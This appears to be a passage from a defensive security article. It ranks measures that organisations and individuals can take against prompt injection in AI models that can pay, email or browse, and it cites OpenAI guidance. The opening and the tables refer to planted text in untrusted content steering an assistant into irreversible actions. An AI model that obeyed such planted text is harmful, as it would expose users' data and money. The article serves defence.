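If an assistant can make irreversible payments, its vendor's first priority should be to have it plan its actions before it reads untrusted content, because a failed task does much less harm than a successful attack.

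Organisations can decide what a vendor's model has access to, even though they can't retrain it. OpenAI's guide advises them to start with an inventory of their agents that records who is responsible for each one, what data it can access and what it can do.

| Rank | What organisations should do | Reason for the rank | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List all assistants and remove one ability from any that has all three | Reduces exposure without waiting for the vendor | Employees may switch to unapproved tools |
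| 2 | Give each assistant only the data its task needs, for as long as it needs it | Makes a successful theft worth less | An email assistant needs the mailbox, which may hold the most valuable data |
| 3 | Practise stopping an assistant and cancelling its access | Shortens an attack and costs users nothing on ordinary days | Somebody has to notice the attack first |
| 4 | Require a person's approval for payments, contracts and mass mailings | Covers rare actions that are hard to undo | Tired employees approve almost anything |

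Individuals have the least control and time, so they should start with decisions they need to make only once. OpenAI recommends using its browser agent without logging in to websites when a task doesn't require it, and giving the agent specific tasks instead of broad authority over the inbox.

| Rank | What individuals should do | Reason for the rank | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disconnect assistants from accounts they don't need | One decision protects those accounts during every later task | The most useful assistants need the inbox |
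| 2 | Protect important accounts with a second login step | Makes stolen passwords worth less | Doesn't protect files that the assistant can already open |
| 3 | Give narrow tasks and read requests to pay or send | Leaves planted text less room to influence the assistant | Takes attention every time, and people miss most dangerous requests |
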